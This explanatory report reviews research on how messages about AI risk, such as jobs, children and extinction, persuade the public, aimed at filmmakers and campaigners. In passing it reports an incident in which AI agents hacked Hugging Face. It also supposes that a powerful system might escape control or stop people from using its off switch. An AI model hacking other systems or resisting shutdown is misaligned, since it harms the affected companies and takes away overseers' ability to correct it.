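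Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also scored very well, and their scores varied the least from message to message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall. Most groups ranked it last or second-to-last of the six themes, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

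These scores only compare the messages with each other. In the invented example they add up to zero, so some messages score below zero even if all four are persuasive. The same table could arise if 30% of people would sign a petition after the jobs message and 27% after the extinction message, or if the figures were 30% and 1%. A campaigner who can use only one slogan should choose jobs in both cases. A film-maker would want to know which case is true, because choosing extinction would lose few signatures in the first.

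With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can strongly affect the theme's average. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the average was about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, which is fair for comparing slogans but puts extinction at a disadvantage. Most people already know how losing a job would hurt them, but they may need several minutes of explanation to see how an AI system could escape human control.

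The test also did not measure whether people learned anything or acted, for example by signing a petition. What people intend can differ greatly from what they do, as the documentary on meat described earlier shows. Even the strong result for jobs may not mean that people would take political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so a film about automation could lead such viewers to take a class rather than contact their representative.

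The team consisted of the two researchers from the Seismic Foundation, one person from the agency Blue State and one from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four take existential risk seriously and presumably did not want messages about it to fail. But they have an interest in showing that their alternative strategy works. In their summary for the Centre, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that this strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". A ranking of short messages cannot establish that, and the paper describes the path from everyday concerns to rules on catastrophic risks as uncertain.

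### A British trial puts jobs in the middle

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, had a similar result for extinction. A technology founder describes the trial in the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then answered questions about their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

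Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Signatures are better evidence of action than the results of a best–worst test, but this figure covers all participants, so it does not show how many signed after reading about extinction. The index score doesn't show this either, and extinction's score of 14 does not mean that it produced a seventh as many signatures as the environment.

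Social Change Lab wanted to help campaigners and promised "actionable evidence" in its Manifund funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*. The proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the group's recent funders, so the group probably welcomed a strong result for the environment. But the researchers registered their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a convenient result afterwards.

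The founder thinks real protests confirm the ranking. About 300 people attended the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, and the residents were trying to stop a single local building project. The comparison suggests that people act more readily when the request is easy and they might win, whatever the subject.

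Officials may also respond differently from the public. According to the same post, three people at ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. Nobody tried a different message on a comparable group of parliamentarians, so it's unclear how much the focus on extinction contributed.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

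Some critics object to extinction messages because they might make people care less about harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues for taking extinction risk seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial that calls narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and urges people to discuss today's risks instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

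The researchers randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. Its last column shows whether each result remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers had registered 69, and at the usual threshold about three would look significant by chance alone.

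| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
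| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the last seven effects are positive, whereas they should be negative if warnings about extinction made people care less about present harms. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. The results are evidence against a large distraction effect, but they do not rule out a small one on how serious people think present harms are.

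Hoes's own wording is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

The experiments also could not test every kind of distraction. A person can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as very serious, but newspaper space, research grants and parliamentary time are limited, so giving more to one risk can leave less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open questions about funding and regulators' attention. A two-hour film may also affect people differently from five headlines.

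Another version of the objection is that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. It does acknowledge a potential for distraction when technology executives resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves. Filmmakers who interview those executives about extinction should therefore ask which rules they oppose.

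### From jobs to Hugging Face

A film can cover both extinction and present-day harms. The American research firm Engagious tried combining them and reports the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they react to each part. Engagious ran one round in late July 2026 and another in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

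The firm recommends that the message start with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy. It should then describe the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It should turn to catastrophic misuse and AI as a threat in its own right only after that, and end with specific rules for governments to adopt.

In the first round, the message cited warnings from the heads of AI companies as evidence that catastrophe was possible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard. Many were horrified, and the later dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

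Engagious does not report the number of participants, name a sponsor or publish scores. Its tests are best treated as qualitative research, which can suggest how people reason but not how many would react the same way. Between rounds, the firm also changed the message by dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber, adding one that AI is dehumanising, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The Hugging Face story is a plausible reason for the improvement, but these other changes could also explain it.

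The tests provide even less evidence for the recommended order, because Engagious doesn't report testing a version that began with the future dangers. The hack also doesn't prove that AI could cause extinction, since it illustrates only one step in the argument. A film that moves straight from the hack to human extinction relies on viewers' shock to make them accept the remaining steps.

In the first round, participants supported six policies, including government tests and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If this is true of the wider public, a campaigner for those policies could leave extinction out, but a teacher who wants students to understand why researchers disagree about AI would still need to include it.

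### What does an audience miss if extinction is left out?

A film about voice-cloning fraud need not mention extinction, but a film presented as a guide to the risks of AI misleads its audience if it omits the most serious one that researchers discuss. Even a 1% chance that eight billion people will die amounts to 80 million expected deaths. This argument depends on the 1% figure, which nobody can verify, so filmmakers should also tell viewers that many experts consider extinction unlikely.

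A film that leaves out loss of control may also lead viewers to support the wrong remedies. Suppose a film about companion chatbots persuades viewers to demand an age limit, and the government introduces one. The limit might protect children, but it would not restrict what a company builds or tests in its own data centre. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns could stall at measures such as parental controls.

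People who have not heard the full argument may think a popular remedy is enough. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely American voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Requiring one by law is a sensible start, but a system might prevent people from using it, for the reason given in the earlier example of the tea-making robot. Viewers who know only about fraud and job losses have no reason to ask whether the switch would work.

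Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for damage. They compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners made climate change tangible by linking it to traffic pollution.

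The comparison with climate change works only in part. Burning less petrol reduces both traffic pollution and climate change, so people who care only about clean air still help limit warming. But a law against deepfakes does nothing to keep an AI agent under control. Rules on testing, audits and incident reporting can deal with both kinds of harm, so a film about present harms does more for long-term safety if it explains those rules. In *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the founder who describes the British trial admits that the step from narrow harms to rules for the most advanced AI is "unproven".

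Education about present harms can also make it harder to explain other risks later. *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* (Laroia and Slaiman, 2026) proposes a public campaign on fraud, deepfakes and dependence on chatbots. The campaign would teach people that chatbots are "predictive text machines" that make mistakes. This is good advice for someone who trusts chatbots too much, but a person who remembers only that phrase may struggle to understand how AI agents could break into another company's systems.

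### Which results really conflict?

The evidence on jobs partly conflicts. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. The American test had no environmental theme, so both results could be true in both countries. Americans might also worry more about losing their jobs because they have weaker legal protection.

The sources disagree more clearly about the trend in public concern. The founder's post, citing the Seismic Foundation, reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the Foundation's survey among others, say concern has held steady at around 60%. The polls may have asked different questions, so neither claim is good evidence that warnings about extinction have failed.

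People's estimates of the risk rose after articles and videos about extinction, as they did after the talk at Harvard, but people in the best–worst test chose extinction messages as the least compelling. These results are compatible, because someone can raise their estimate from 5% to 10% and still care more about their job.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are also consistent with the message test. Their participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones even after reading headlines about catastrophe, which fits the high scores for jobs. Given their finding on distraction, a film-maker can include extinction without much fear of making viewers indifferent to present harms, but the finding doesn't show that including it will make anyone act.

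### Fear and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour by showing people a danger. According to the usual theory, it works best when people believe that they can act and that acting will help. Otherwise they may deal with the fear by dismissing the danger or avoiding the subject.

A film about present harms can offer ordinary viewers practical ways to protect themselves, which a film about extinction can't. A family worried about voice cloning, for example, can agree on a password for emergencies. Laroia and Slaiman suggest tools for checking whether a recording is real, and training that teaches workers their rights if an employer uses AI to monitor them.

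This makes the message tests harder to interpret. People may rank extinction last because they find it implausible, because it frightens them too much, or because they see nothing they could do about it. In the British trial, participants could sign a petition for AI regulation, but they may have thought it more likely to help with pollution from data centres than with a superintelligence. If helplessness is the main problem, filmmakers could address it by offering viewers a more useful action, without changing the film's subject.

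The evidence that fear without a remedy backfires is mixed. After *The Day After*, some people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war, but more of them said they intended to try. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. This advice is reasonable, but it is no reason to leave extinction out of a film, because the film can describe extinction as possible and avoidable.

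In the dial tests, conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that governments would enforce rules competently. A film about extinction could therefore end with one specific proposal, such as government safety tests for the most powerful systems, and explain who would run the tests and what would happen if a system failed.
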